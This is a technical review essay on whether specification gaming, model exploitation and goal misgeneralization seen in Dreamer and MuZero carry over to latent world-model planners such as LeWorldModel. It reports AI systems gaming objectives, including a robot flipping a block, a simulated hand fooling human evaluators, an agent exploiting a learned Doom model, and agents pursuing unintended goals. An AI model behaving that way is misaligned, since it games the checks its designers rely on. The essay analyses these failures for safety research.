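# Specification gaming in Dreamer and MuZero agents as evidence about latent world-model planners

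## How Dreamer, MuZero and joint-embedding planners choose actions

Dreamer and MuZero are reinforcement learning agents, which act, receive a numerical reward, and adjust their behavior to collect more of it. Both learn a model of their environment and use it to predict where their actions would lead. DeepMind introduced MuZero in 2019 to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games. Dreamer is a series of agents, and its third version, DreamerV3, was the first program to collect diamonds in *Minecraft* from scratch, without human play to copy.

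Joint-embedding planners, a newer family, also predict the results of actions, but they are trained without rewards. The user supplies an image of the desired outcome, and the planner searches for actions whose predicted result is close to that image in a learned representation space. Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC controls robot arms this way. LeWorldModel, a much smaller system from Mila, New York University and other institutions, handles simulated pushing, reaching and navigation tasks.

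Agents that learn from reward have a long record of strange failures. Some collect reward without doing the intended task, some act on false predictions, and some pursue the wrong goal when their environment changes. Joint-embedding planners have a much shorter record, so these earlier failures are an obvious place to look for warnings. Whether the warnings apply depends on which components the two families share, since the term "world model" covers quite different systems.

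### The parts of an agent

In Push-T, for example, an agent has to push a T-shaped block across a flat surface to a target position. Researchers often use this simulated task to test planners. The agent receives an image, and an encoder network turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers (192 in LeWorldModel) that represents the image in all later steps. A second network, the world model, takes an embedding and an action and predicts the next embedding. Feeding each prediction back in with another action produces a rollout, a forecast several steps long. Errors tend to accumulate because each step builds on the one before.

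An agent has to score its forecasts to choose an action. In reinforcement learning, the score is based on the reward, a number that the environment returns after each step under a rule the designers wrote. For Push-T, the reward might be 1 when the block is in place and 0 otherwise. Distant rewards are hard to forecast one at a time, so many agents also learn a value function, or critic, which estimates the total future reward from a given state. A policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. A cost is a score for which lower is better, such as the block's distance from its target.

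### DreamerV3: a policy trained on predicted futures

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes a world model that predicts the next embedding and has separate outputs that predict the reward and whether the episode will continue. A decoder also reconstructs the original image, which pushes the encoder to keep information about what the image contained. The agent has two other networks, an actor (the policy) and a critic.

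Training runs in a cycle. The agent acts in the real environment and stores what happened. The world model learns from those stored stretches of experience. Then, starting from stored states, the actor and the world model generate rollouts up to a horizon of 16 steps, with no contact with the environment at all. Each state in a rollout gets a score, the λ-return:

G(t) = r(t) + γ · c(t) · [(1 − λ) · v(t) + λ · G(t+1)], with G(T) = v(T) at the last step T

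Here r(t) is the predicted reward, c(t) the predicted chance that the episode continues, and v(t) the critic's estimate. The discount γ, set to 0.997, makes later rewards count slightly less. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the score relies on predicted rewards rather than the critic's estimates. At 0 the score is one predicted reward plus the critic's estimate of what follows, and at 1 it is all the predicted rewards up to the horizon plus the critic's estimate of what comes after. The critic learns to predict these scores. The actor learns to favour actions that score above the critic's estimate, and a small bonus for randomness keeps it trying different actions.

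Networks produce every quantity in that formula except γ and λ, as well as the states at which those quantities are computed. The critic's estimate can make up most of the score. If a task gives a reward of 1 at every step and the discount is 0.997, the total discounted return is about 333. The first 16 steps contribute less than 16 of that, so about 95% of the score is the critic's estimate of rewards beyond the end of the rollout.

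DreamerV3 trains its actor entirely on predicted trajectories. Its critic also trains, at a lower weight, on the stored real rewards, and new experience keeps arriving while the other networks learn. When DreamerV3 acts, it samples an action from the actor without looking ahead, so any optimization that could find a flaw in the model happens during training.

### MuZero: a tree search at every decision

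MuZero does look ahead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) splits it into three functions. A representation function turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is an embedding in the sense above. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward. A prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a value estimate and a policy.

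To train these, the designers run the model forward five steps from a point in stored play, using the actions the agent really took. They penalize differences between the predicted reward and the reward received, and between the predicted policy and the move probabilities produced by the search. They also compare the predicted value with the final outcome in board games or, in Atari, with the sum of several real rewards and a search-based estimate of the rest.

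The only other term in the objective is a standard penalty on large network weights. MuZero has no decoder to reconstruct the image, and it isn't trained to make its hidden state match the true state of the environment. Two screens that look different can share a hidden state if they lead to the same rewards, values and moves. The world model can therefore leave out visual detail it doesn't need, but it is also hard to inspect because there is no predicted image to compare with what happened.

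MuZero chooses each move using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures. Each simulation follows a path from the current hidden state, adds a new state at the end, and passes that state's estimated value back up the path. The policy network's output (the "policy prior") guides which branches the search explores. The search scores a path by combining the predicted rewards along it with the predicted value at its end, much as in Dreamer's formula. After 800 simulations in board games, or 50 in Atari, the agent samples a move in proportion to how often the search visited each option. It then stores the real result for the next round of training.

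### LeWorldModel and V-JEPA 2-AC: distance to a goal image

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder and a predictor together on logs of images and actions, without rewards or task labels. The training objective is to bring the predicted embedding of the next image close to the actual one. On its own, this objective allows a useless solution, which researchers call collapse, where the encoder gives every image the same embedding and every prediction is perfect. A second term discourages collapse by pushing the overall distribution of embeddings toward a spread-out bell curve.

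Planning begins with two images, one of the present and one of the goal, which the encoder turns into z(1) and z(goal). For any candidate sequence of actions, the predictor rolls forward from z(1) to a final predicted embedding ẑ(H), where H is the number of steps in the plan. The cost of the plan is

C = ‖ẑ(H) − z(goal)‖²

The formula adds up the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two lists. It uses only the final state of the forecast, so what the plan does along the way doesn't affect the result unless it leaves traces in that state.

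The planner searches for a good plan with the cross-entropy method (CEM). It draws 300 random action sequences, scores each one, keeps the best 30, fits a new normal distribution to those and draws 300 more from it. Maes and colleagues repeat this for up to 30 rounds on Push-T and 10 on their other tasks, so each planning decision involves scoring up to 9,000 plans on Push-T and 3,000 on the others. Each plan covers five model steps of five actions each, and the agent carries out all 25 actions before it observes the environment again.

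V-JEPA 2-AC follows the same outline with several differences. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, first train the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video and then freeze it. The predictor comes afterwards, and learns from under 62 hours of video of a robot arm under human remote control; it also receives the position of the arm's gripper. The cost is the sum of absolute differences between predicted and goal embeddings, not of squared ones:

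C = ‖ẑ(H) − z(goal)‖₁

The robot executes only the first action of a plan, then takes a new picture and plans again. In the set-up with reported timings, each plan was one step long, and each action took 16 seconds and ten rounds of 800 samples.

Assran and colleagues use two measures that leave less room for failure. They cap each sampled motion at about 13 centimetres, because larger motions are rare in the training data and the model predicts their results less reliably. For pick-and-place tasks, they also supply two intermediate goal images before the final one, and the planner switches from one to the next on a fixed schedule. People have therefore already done the long-range part of the planning. It is unclear how the arm would perform with a single distant goal and no cap, and Assran and colleagues name long horizons as a limitation.

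Neither planner has a value function or a policy, but both descend from a wider architecture Yann LeCun proposed in 2022 that includes a trainable critic.

### What is learned and what is fixed

| Part | DreamerV3 | MuZero | LeWorldModel | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Learned, with image reconstruction | Learned, only through errors in reward, value and policy | Learned together with the dynamics | Learned from internet video, then frozen |
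| Dynamics | Learned | Learned | Learned | Learned from robot video |
| Reward or cost | Learned reward | Learned reward | Fixed formula: squared distance to the goal's embedding | Fixed formula: sum of absolute differences from the goal's embedding |
| Value | Learned | Learned | Absent | Absent |
| Policy | Learned; picks every action | Learned; steers the search | Absent; CEM searches instead | Absent; CEM searches instead |
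| Data collection | The agent's own play, throughout training | The agent's own play, throughout training | Fixed logs | Fixed logs of a human-operated arm |

In the cost row, "fixed" means that the designers choose the formula and training doesn't change it. But the formula measures the distance between embeddings, which do depend on training. In the extreme case, a collapsed encoder gives every image the same embedding. Every actual outcome is then at distance zero from every goal, so the formula indicates perfect success whatever the block is doing.

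Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested a less extreme version of this in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*. They trained LeWorldModel with and without the term that prevents collapse, and kept the planner's cost formula the same. With the term, the highest cost in a set of random plans was between 3 and 30 times the lowest. Without it, the ratio fell to about 1.005, so the search had almost no basis for preferring one plan to another, and success on Push-T fell from 49.3% to 2.0%.

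Wang and colleagues also work out when a distance between embeddings can be trusted to put plans in the right order. Write c(real) for the true distance between a plan's end state and the goal, and c(latent) for the distance the planner computes (without the square, which does not affect the order). Suppose the encoder never shrinks a true distance by more than a factor μ or stretches it by more than a factor L, and suppose the predicted final embedding is off by at most ε. Then

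μ · c(real) − ε ≤ c(latent) ≤ L · c(real) + ε

Even with a perfect forecast (ε = 0), the encoder's distortion remains. If L is well above μ, a plan that ends further from the goal can still get the lower cost. LeWorldModel's training does not ensure that the limits L and μ exist, let alone that they are close together, so the inequality is more useful for showing where errors come from than as a guarantee.

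It also gives a reason to distinguish a plan's predicted cost from its realized cost. The formula computes the predicted cost from the forecast and the realized cost from the camera image taken after the plan ends. A gap between the two suggests an error in the dynamics model. If both are low but the block is still in the wrong place, the problem is in the encoder or the goal image.

The row on data collection may matter as much as the row on cost. Suppose DreamerV3's reward predictor overestimates the reward in some state. The actor learns to go there, the agent receives less reward than predicted, and that result is added to the predictor's training data. The error therefore tends to correct itself, though slowly and with some loss of reward. MuZero has the same feedback loop, but a planner trained on fixed logs, such as LeWorldModel, does not. Its weights don't change while it plans, so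 a new camera image corrects its information about where the block is but doesn't fix the faulty prediction, which can affect the next search too.

### Four ways to fail

Specification gaming belongs to the row for reward or cost. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use the term for behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective and misses its intended outcome. In one of their examples, the designers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and paid it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn this idea, which they call reward hacking, into a comparison of policies. Let J(π, R) be the average discounted total that a policy π earns under reward R. A true reward R and a stand-in R′ are hackable if there are two policies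 π and π′ for which

J(π, R) > J(π′, R) while J(π′, R′) > J(π, R′)

so that moving to the policy with the better stand-in score makes the true result worse.

For Dreamer and MuZero, the specification is the reward rule that the designers built into the environment. The agent learns a copy of this rule, and even a perfect copy will reproduce its flaws. For a joint-embedding planner, the specification consists of the goal image, the distance formula and the encoder. Gaming it would mean reaching a state whose embedding is close to that of the goal image even though the goal has not been achieved. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar case in a system that learned its reward from human judgements. A simulated hand hovered between the camera and an object, and the evaluators thought it was grasping the object. A distance computed from a single camera image could be gamed in the same way.

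Model exploitation belongs to the row for dynamics. The agent chooses behaviour that looks good only because the world model forecasts its results wrongly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal version by keeping the reward the same and swapping the model instead. With M for the way the real environment behaves and M′ for the learned model, the pair is exploitable if two policies exist for which

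J(π, M) > J(π′, M) while J(π′, M′) > J(π, M′)

A model meets this condition, and so counts as exploitable in this sense, if a misleading pair of policies exists, even if no search ever finds it in practice.

Whether model exploitation counts as specification gaming depends on how the terms are used. Krakovna and colleagues include the exploitation of simulator bugs, such as a simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, and a learned world model is a kind of simulator. The two are still worth separating because a more accurate world model helps against model exploitation but does not fix a badly chosen reward. Dreamer's learned reward is harder to classify. When it is too high in some state, the error is in a network's prediction of the environment, not in the reward rule the designers chose. This case therefore fits better with model exploitation, although the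 formal definition assumes a single shared reward and so does not cover it.

Goal misgeneralization belongs mainly to the rows for policy and value. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a failure in which a system trained with correct feedback keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. In a standard example, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) retells, a game-playing agent earned reward only for collecting a coin. Collecting the coin coincided with reaching the end of the level during training, and the agent learned to go to the end. When Shah and colleagues flipped another agent's input image upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which they count as a loss of competence rather than goal misgeneralization.

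This failure can also come from a learned reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that if an agent plans with a systematically biased reward model, a better dynamics model could worsen the problem, because the agent would pursue the wrong goal more competently. Model exploitation is different because a better dynamics model fixes it.

LeWorldModel and V-JEPA 2-AC have no policy, value function or learned reward, so they lack most of the components that could learn a wrong goal. The user supplies the goal as an image at run time, but the encoder could still misrepresent it. If the robot's arm ends up next to the cube in nearly every training log, the embedding might capture the arm's position much more accurately than the cube's. A planner would then match the arm's position in the goal image and neglect the cube. This would look much like goal misgeneralization,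 although the definition does not strictly fit a system whose training never included a goal.

Failed exploration belongs in the data collection row. An agent that learns from its own play may never reach the situations it would need to learn from. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) observe in *What model does MuZero learn?* that simple exploration methods, such as taking a random action every so often, often fail when rewards are sparse. DreamerV3's bonus for randomness is roughly this simple, though its designers scale returns so that the bonus counts for more when rewards are rare. A planner that works from fixed logs does not explore and inherits any gaps in them, so Maes and colleagues ask that the logs cover the environment's dynamics well enough, regardless of who or what produced them.

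### Telling gaming from ordinary error

Three conditions together distinguish specification gaming from a learned agent's other errors. First, the agent's own score (a predicted return, a search value or a predicted cost) indicates success. Second, the agent fails to achieve the task's purpose. Third, the optimization selected for the error, so the error shaped the agent's choice of behavior and did not merely hurt its performance.

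V-JEPA 2-AC's cost function shows a clear case of ordinary error. Assran and colleagues plotted it over a range of possible arm movements for one reaching task, and its lowest point lay in the right direction but at about half the correct distance. An arm that follows this function falls short, photographs the scene, and moves again. In the reaching trials, the arm still ended within 4 centimetres of the target.

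A failed LeWorldModel run comes much closer to gaming. In *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a robot arm has to move a cube. They restored the simulator to the moment of a bad decision and tried another plan from the same pool of CEM candidates. The agent's chosen plan had a predicted cost of 2.87, against 55.00 for the alternative. Its realized cost was 227.16, against 81.32 for the alternative, which completed the task. The predicted cost therefore indicated success for a plan that failed. The realized cost ranked the two plans correctly, so the fault lies in the dynamics, and this is model exploitation, if it is exploitation at all.

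The forecast was wrong by about 224 for the chosen plan and by about 26 for the other, as one would expect if CEM had drifted toward plans that the model overrates. But this is a single comparison, from a failure the researchers picked as representative. Comparing the chosen plan's error with the errors of many ordinary plans from the same starting point would better show whether the search favored plans with large forecast errors. If the forecasts are equally bad for all of them, the agent simply has a poor model.

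Wang and colleagues built a similar measurement, which compares the planner's ranking of candidate plans with the true ranking at the start of a CEM search, halfway through, and among the final survivors. A drop in agreement toward the end may mean that the search is exploiting the model's errors, but it may also occur because the survivors resemble one another, and near-equal plans are hard to rank even with a good model. The direction of the error is also informative. Ordinary noise makes some forecasts too optimistic and others too pessimistic, whereas a search that exploits errors selects the optimistic ones. Some of this selection happens whenever a planner picks the best of many noisy estimates, and a small amount is harmless if the task still gets done. Stronger evidence comes from giving the search more rounds or more samples. If the predicted cost keeps falling while the real outcome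 gets worse, the extra search is exploiting the model's errors.

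## Theory: can an agent with a correct, fixed objective still be misled by its model?

An agent with a correct, fixed objective can still be misled by its model, because it applies the objective to predicted outcomes and the predictions may be wrong. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of an agent in a maze whose world model lets it pass through walls. A real route to the goal takes seven steps, but the model also predicts a three-step route through a wall. An agent rewarded for arriving quickly will choose the shorter route and walk into the wall, even though the reward is correct.

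This question applies directly to joint-embedding planners, since designers fix the formula for the planner's objective in advance. Two papers from 2026 work out how far a fixed objective protects an agent from being misled by an imperfect model.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a learned model as exploitable when it reverses the true order of two policies under the same reward, so errors that leave the order intact don't count. In one of the paper's examples, an environment with three states and two actions, the learned model mixes the true transition probabilities with 30% pure chance. Its estimates of how much reward the policies collect are wrong, but it still ranks them correctly across a range of policies, from never choosing the first action to always choosing it.

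In the matching definition of reward hacking by Skalse and colleagues, the reversal comes from a stand-in reward. Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each truly worth 1. A stand-in reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom leaves out the third room but never reverses a true preference. If the stand-in counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together, which is truly worth twice as much.

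### Almost every imperfect model is exploitable

Skalse and colleagues proved that such reversals are nearly impossible to avoid when the agent can choose from a large set of policies, meaning one that contains some policy and every policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities. If two rewards rank the policies in such a set differently, they also reverse the order of at least one pair, unless one of the rewards gives every policy the same score.

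*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the same statement for models, but with a different argument. A policy's value is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the discounted number of visits. The older proof relies on this sum being linear in the reward. Value is not linear in the model, because changing a transition at one step changes where the agent is at every later step.

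The new proof can be pictured as two landscapes over the set of policies, where height is a policy's real value in one and its value according to the learned model in the other. At any policy, each landscape has a direction of steepest climb. If the two directions differ, some small step goes uphill in one landscape and downhill in the other, and the policies at either end of that step form a reversed pair. A region of policies can therefore avoid reversed pairs only if the directions agree throughout it. But in a finite environment, value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so agreement in a small region forces agreement everywhere. The true and learned values then rank all policies identically.

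Restricting the agent to good policies does not help, because the theorem also covers the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best achievable value, however narrow the margin. It also covers the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

Still, the theorem proves only that a reversed pair of policies exists. The two may differ in value by a billionth, and a search may never compare them, so the theorem doesn't show how often exploitation happens. Skalse and colleagues write of their own result that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also includes harmless cases. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change would have a high true reward and a low stand-in reward, which is enough to make the rewards hackable, but training it to wash dishes is very unlikely to produce that policy.

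*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition of reward hacking that is closer to what one would want to measure. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulator, under which the proxy reward and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy does. Similarly, one could test whether the plans of a planner trained on logs turn out worse than the behavior in the logs.

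There is some reason to think harmful errors cluster. Bhamidipaty and colleagues accept that exploitation is essentially unavoidable in theory, but they expect it mainly where training data is sparse and the model is uncertain. They therefore collected judgements about which of two predicted trajectories looked more realistic, focusing on the uncertain parts of the model. In ten-by-ten mazes, 1,600 simulated judgements raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%. They did not test whether an agent would exploit the remaining errors.

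### Exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking

A learned model may rank policy π′ above policy π when π is better in reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows how to turn this into a case of reward hacking. The construction uses the real environment instead of the learned model and gives each state-action pair a new reward, equal to how often π′ visits it minus how often π does. Policy π′ scores higher under the new reward and π scores higher under the original, so the two rewards are hackable.

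No designer would write this new reward, and the planner never computes it. The construction relates two definitions, but it doesn't imply that methods for improving badly written rewards would fix a faulty model.

The reverse conversion fails. A machine with two buttons gives a counterexample. One reward counts only presses of the left button, and another counts only presses of the right. The rewards rank "always left" and "always right" in opposite order, so they are hackable. But what the buttons do to the machine doesn't affect either policy's total reward, so any world model, however wrong, will rank these two policies correctly. (This doesn't hold for a policy that reacts to the machine's state, because its total does depend on what the buttons do.) A record of gamed rewards in Dreamer or MuZero is therefore not, on its own, evidence that a planner's world model is exploitable.

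A search such as CEM scores a limited number of plans, which might seem to offer a way around the theorem about large policy sets. For rewards there is a partial escape. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for a finite set of policies and any true reward, some stand-in reward differs from it in ranking but never reverses a true preference. The two rewards disagree only about ties: the stand-in may score unequal policies as equal, or equal ones as unequal. (The 2026 paper adds a missing technical condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.)

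Models come with no such guarantee. The counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy earns 1 at every step, another earns 0 at every step, and the third earns 1 in one state and 0 in the other. Every possible model ranks these policies correctly, with the third between the other two. Since no model ranks them differently, none can differ harmlessly. The counterexample removes the guarantee but doesn't show exploitation in a finite set, and the paper leaves open which conditions might restore the guarantee.

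### The safe horizon

Tiny reversals rarely matter in practice, so the paper also defines a relaxed version. Two models are ε-exploitable if some policy π beats another policy π′ by more than ε in reality, while π′ beats π by more than ε in the learned model. Limiting how far ahead the agent looks can rule this out.

Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the learned model assigns to the wrong next states, over all states and actions. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter under a discount of γ. No ε-exploitation is possible while the effective horizon is at most

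H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The safe horizon is 11 steps when ε is 1, the most that an agent can earn in a single step, and δ is 0.01. Extending it to 101 steps requires a δ of 0.0001, so looking about ten times further ahead takes a model a hundred times more accurate. DreamerV3's discount of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of about 333. For that horizon to be safe, the model could misplace no more than about nine millionths of the probability in any transition.

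The proof rests on a result from Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, about how much one policy's value can differ between two models. The real and predicted distributions of states start out identical, and at each step at least a share 1 − δ of their overlap survives. Adding up the damage over an effective horizon h gives a largest possible error of

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

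ε-exploitation requires the learned model's errors about π and π′ to add up to more than 2ε. Each error is at most B, so B must be greater than ε. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives the safe horizon.

The formula is the best possible in general, since the paper constructs an environment where ε-exploitation begins as soon as the horizon exceeds H. For a particular model, however, it can greatly overestimate the exploitation. In two exploitable examples with an effective horizon of 10, the largest actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the formula allowed up to 8.79 and 8.52. The smaller reversal came from the less accurate model, so δ alone doesn't determine how bad the exploitation will be.

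Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that an agent that plans with a model estimated from data can find a better policy by using a shorter horizon than the one in its objective.

The formula itself is hard to apply to LeWorldModel. The theorem assumes finite numbers of states and actions, whereas embeddings and robot motions are continuous. Rounding them to a grid would not be enough, because LeWorldModel predicts a single next embedding instead of a spread of possibilities, and the theorem's error measure ignores how far apart two states are. In a deterministic environment, each prediction therefore counts as either exactly right or entirely wrong. One slightly wrong transition anywhere sets δ to 1 and shrinks the safe horizon to 1 + ε steps.

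### How much a misled planner can lose

*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by measuring errors in the planner's own cost. Its planner, like LeWorldModel, chooses the plan whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal's embedding. A plan's true cost is the same distance computed from the real outcome. Regret is the true cost of the chosen plan minus that of the best available plan.

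Let g be the largest gap, in either direction, between the predicted and true cost of any candidate plan. Regret, the true cost of the chosen plan minus that of the truly best plan, is then at most 2g.

1. B's true cost is at most its predicted cost plus g, because no forecast is off by more than g.
2. B's predicted cost is no higher than A's, because the planner chose B.
3. A's predicted cost is at most its true cost plus g.

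Putting the steps together,

true(B) ≤ predicted(B) + g ≤ predicted(A) + g ≤ true(A) + 2g

Here is an invented example with two plans:

| Plan | True cost | Predicted cost | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 1 too high |
| B | 9 | 1 | 8 too low |

The planner picks B because 1 is lower than 3. Its regret is 9 − 2 = 7. The largest gap is 8, so the bound is 16.

Regret can reach the full bound. If A's true cost were 2 and B's were 10, and the model predicted 6 for both, g would be 4. A planner that broke the tie by choosing B would have a regret of 8. Lobel and Parr found the same factor of two for an agent that learns the best policy for a wrong model, since the model can underrate the best policy and overrate the one the agent adopts.

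The proof assumes nothing about how the model works, and it also holds for squared distances. It requires the planner to find the plan with the lowest predicted cost, which CEM may not do. If the predicted cost of CEM's plan is η above the minimum, the same steps give a bound of 2g + η.

In the cube-moving failure that Zeng and colleagues recorded, the chosen plan's realized cost was about 146 higher than the alternative's. The larger of the two forecast errors was about 224, so the bound on regret for this pair of plans was about 449, roughly three times the actual regret.

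The guarantee also covers only performance as measured in the embedding space. If the encoder places a failed outcome close to the goal image, the planner can have zero regret and still fail the task.

### Errors that attract the search

In the invented example, the planner chooses badly because the model underestimates the cost of plan B. If the model had instead predicted a cost of 20 for plan B, its error would have been larger, but the planner would have chosen plan A and lost nothing. A planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, so it may choose a bad plan whose cost is underestimated. You et al. call such a plan a "hole".

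Search makes holes more dangerous. Each round of CEM draws new samples near the plans with the lowest predicted costs, so one sample that lands near a hole by chance can pull later samples into it. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes the same tendency in planners built on LeWorldModel, where the optimizer keeps returning to action sequences that look better than they are because of the model's errors.

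You and colleagues write that only underestimates affect regret, but the inequality they prove is slightly weaker:

regret ≤ (overestimate of the best plan's cost) + (depth of the deepest hole)

For the two invented plans this gives 1 + 8 = 9, much closer to the true regret of 7 than the earlier bound of 16. The first term is needed because overestimates can also cause regret. Suppose the model had predicted B's cost correctly, as 9, but had predicted 10 for A. The planner would again choose B, with a regret of 7, without any underestimate. Overestimates are probably less dangerous in practice, because there are usually many good plans and the model would have to overestimate the cost of all of them, whereas one severe underestimate is enough to mislead the planner.

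A low average error does little to stop an agent from choosing a plan whose cost its model badly underestimates. Suppose CEM scores 9,000 plans, and the model predicts the cost of 8,999 of them exactly but underestimates the cost of one bad plan by 8. The average error is below 0.001, but if the bad plan has the lowest predicted cost, the agent carries it out.

A planner's candidate actions also lead to states that the training logs may not contain. If the planner visits no state more than, say, 50 times as often as the logs do, the model's mean squared prediction error on the planner's states is at most 50 times its error on the logs. Even this weak bound fails if the planner reaches states that never occur in the logs, because a model can predict every logged transition perfectly and still be wrong by any amount elsewhere.

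The correlation between training error and success need not fall to zero, although You et al. conclude that it must. Models that predict well on the logs might also tend to predict well elsewhere, though nothing guarantees it. Whether they do is an empirical question, and in You et al.'s planning experiments the correlation was close to zero.

### Linear models and the size of the gap

A purely linear world model can still mislead a planner. You et al. argue that such a model has no holes, because its predicted cost forms a single bowl without a misleading second dip, but the bottom of that bowl can be in the wrong place. For example, a model that predicts each new position in a maze as the old position plus the step taken is linear and exactly right in open space. If the logs contain no collisions, its training error is zero, yet it still predicts that an agent can walk through a wall. When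 a plan has too few steps to go around the wall, the plan with the lowest predicted cost runs straight into it.

To estimate the gap g from properties of the model, You and colleagues assume that the learned dynamics are linear. The next embedding is a matrix F times the present one, plus another matrix times the action. They also assume that the error in a single step is at most e + k·r, where e is the error on the training data, r is the distance from that data, and k is the rate at which errors grow with distance. Over a plan of H steps, this leads to

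regret ≤ 2 · (1 + ‖F‖ + ‖F²‖ + … + ‖F^(H−1)‖) · (e + k·r)

with r now the greatest distance from the data that any candidate plan reaches. The sum in the middle measures how much earlier errors grow as the model feeds its predictions back in. More training on the same logs can lower e, but it has no reliable effect on k. You and colleagues suggest collecting data on the missing situations, or adding a penalty to the cost of plans that stray from the data.

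In tests of this reasoning on artificial systems with known dynamics, regret was zero when the system was truly linear or when actions barely moved it away from the data. When the system was nonlinear and actions moved it further from the data, average regret rose to 11.9 in the worst setting, where the bound was 564. LeWorldModel's predictor is a nonlinear network, so this formula doesn't strictly apply to it, although the simpler bound of 2g does.

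### Replanning

The theorems so far apply to a fixed policy or a complete plan. Many planners carry out only the beginning of a plan, observe the result, and make a new plan, as V-JEPA 2-AC does after every action. Each new observation removes the accumulated forecast error, so a short horizon with frequent replanning might keep exploitation small. But the agent might also repeat the same mistake. After bumping into a wall, it can see where it is, but if its model still predicts a way through, the next plan may lead into the wall again. Neither paper proves which effect is stronger.

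*HaM-World* (2026) tests different horizon lengths with a CEM planner that replans at every step. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, returns on three of the tasks were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the planner's usual setting. The planner may have exploited errors in the model, but the drop could also come from a poorer search, because CEM had to choose more actions with the same number of samples.

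Replanning also changes which forecast matters. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, studied planners in the style of LeWorldModel that execute only the first part of each plan. The cost still depends on the predicted state at the plan's end, which the agent replans before reaching. Performance recovered on Push-T and on a two-room navigation task when the cost instead scored the state at which execution stops. For such a planner, a bad forecast of the plan's end does no harm if the first few actions are good. A plan with little regret over its full length can still begin with bad actions.

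## Catalogues of gaming and studies of goal misgeneralization: how few involve learned world models

Theorems can show that a planner might exploit its world model, but finding out whether agents do so requires records of real failures. Researchers have gathered such records in public lists for years. Very few entries involve an agent with a learned world model, and none of those counted below is a failure of Dreamer or MuZero.

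### What the lists contain

Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind started the best-known list of specification gaming examples by merging several older lists, and announced it in *Specification gaming examples in AI*. Anyone can submit an entry. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the list in a public code repository, has 62 entries, the newest from 2021. In many entries, evolutionary algorithms, which keep the best of many random variants, exploited errors in physics simulators. In others, reinforcement learning agents found a loophole in a reward.

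Only three of the 62 entries involve a learned model of how the environment behaves. In one, an agent with such a model was rewarded for the forward speed of a simulated animal, and ended up with a spinning animal and an overflow error in the simulator. The loophole was in the reward and the simulator, so an agent without a world model could have used it too. Another entry describes how planners often choose plans that pass through the parts of the environment their model predicts worst, but it includes no specific incident. The third is the only one of the three that documents an incident of model exploitation, in which an agent learned to play the video game *Doom* inside a learned model and found movements that stopped the model's monsters from shooting.

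The entry closest to MuZero describes a reimplementation of AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, that learned to pass forever. Like MuZero, AlphaGo searches a tree of possible moves, but it works out their results from the rules of Go, so it has no learned dynamics to exploit.

Another entry is relevant because its designers specified the task with goal images, although it doesn't involve a world model. A robot had to push a green object onto a red marker. Its reward was the probability, according to a trained classifier, that the camera image showed success. The robot found a peculiar arm movement that raised this probability to 1.0 while the object was still off the marker, because the classifier hadn't been trained on failures of that kind. Measuring the embedding distance to a goal image might have prevented this, because an odd arm position doesn't match the goal image and would normally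 increase the distance. This would work only if the encoder gave the odd position a clearly different embedding.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behavior, most of them newly told by the researchers involved. Sixteen cover superhuman play and reward hacking. Among those, the only agent with a learned world model is again the *Doom* agent, and neither Dreamer nor MuZero appears. The other ten come from work on large pretrained models and on scientific discovery.

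DeepMind keeps a separate public spreadsheet for goal misgeneralization. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) invited submissions to it and described two cases. In one, an agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe the negative reward. In the other, researchers gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of algebra questions with two unknowns each. Given a question with no unknowns, it still asked a question such as "What's 6?" before answering.

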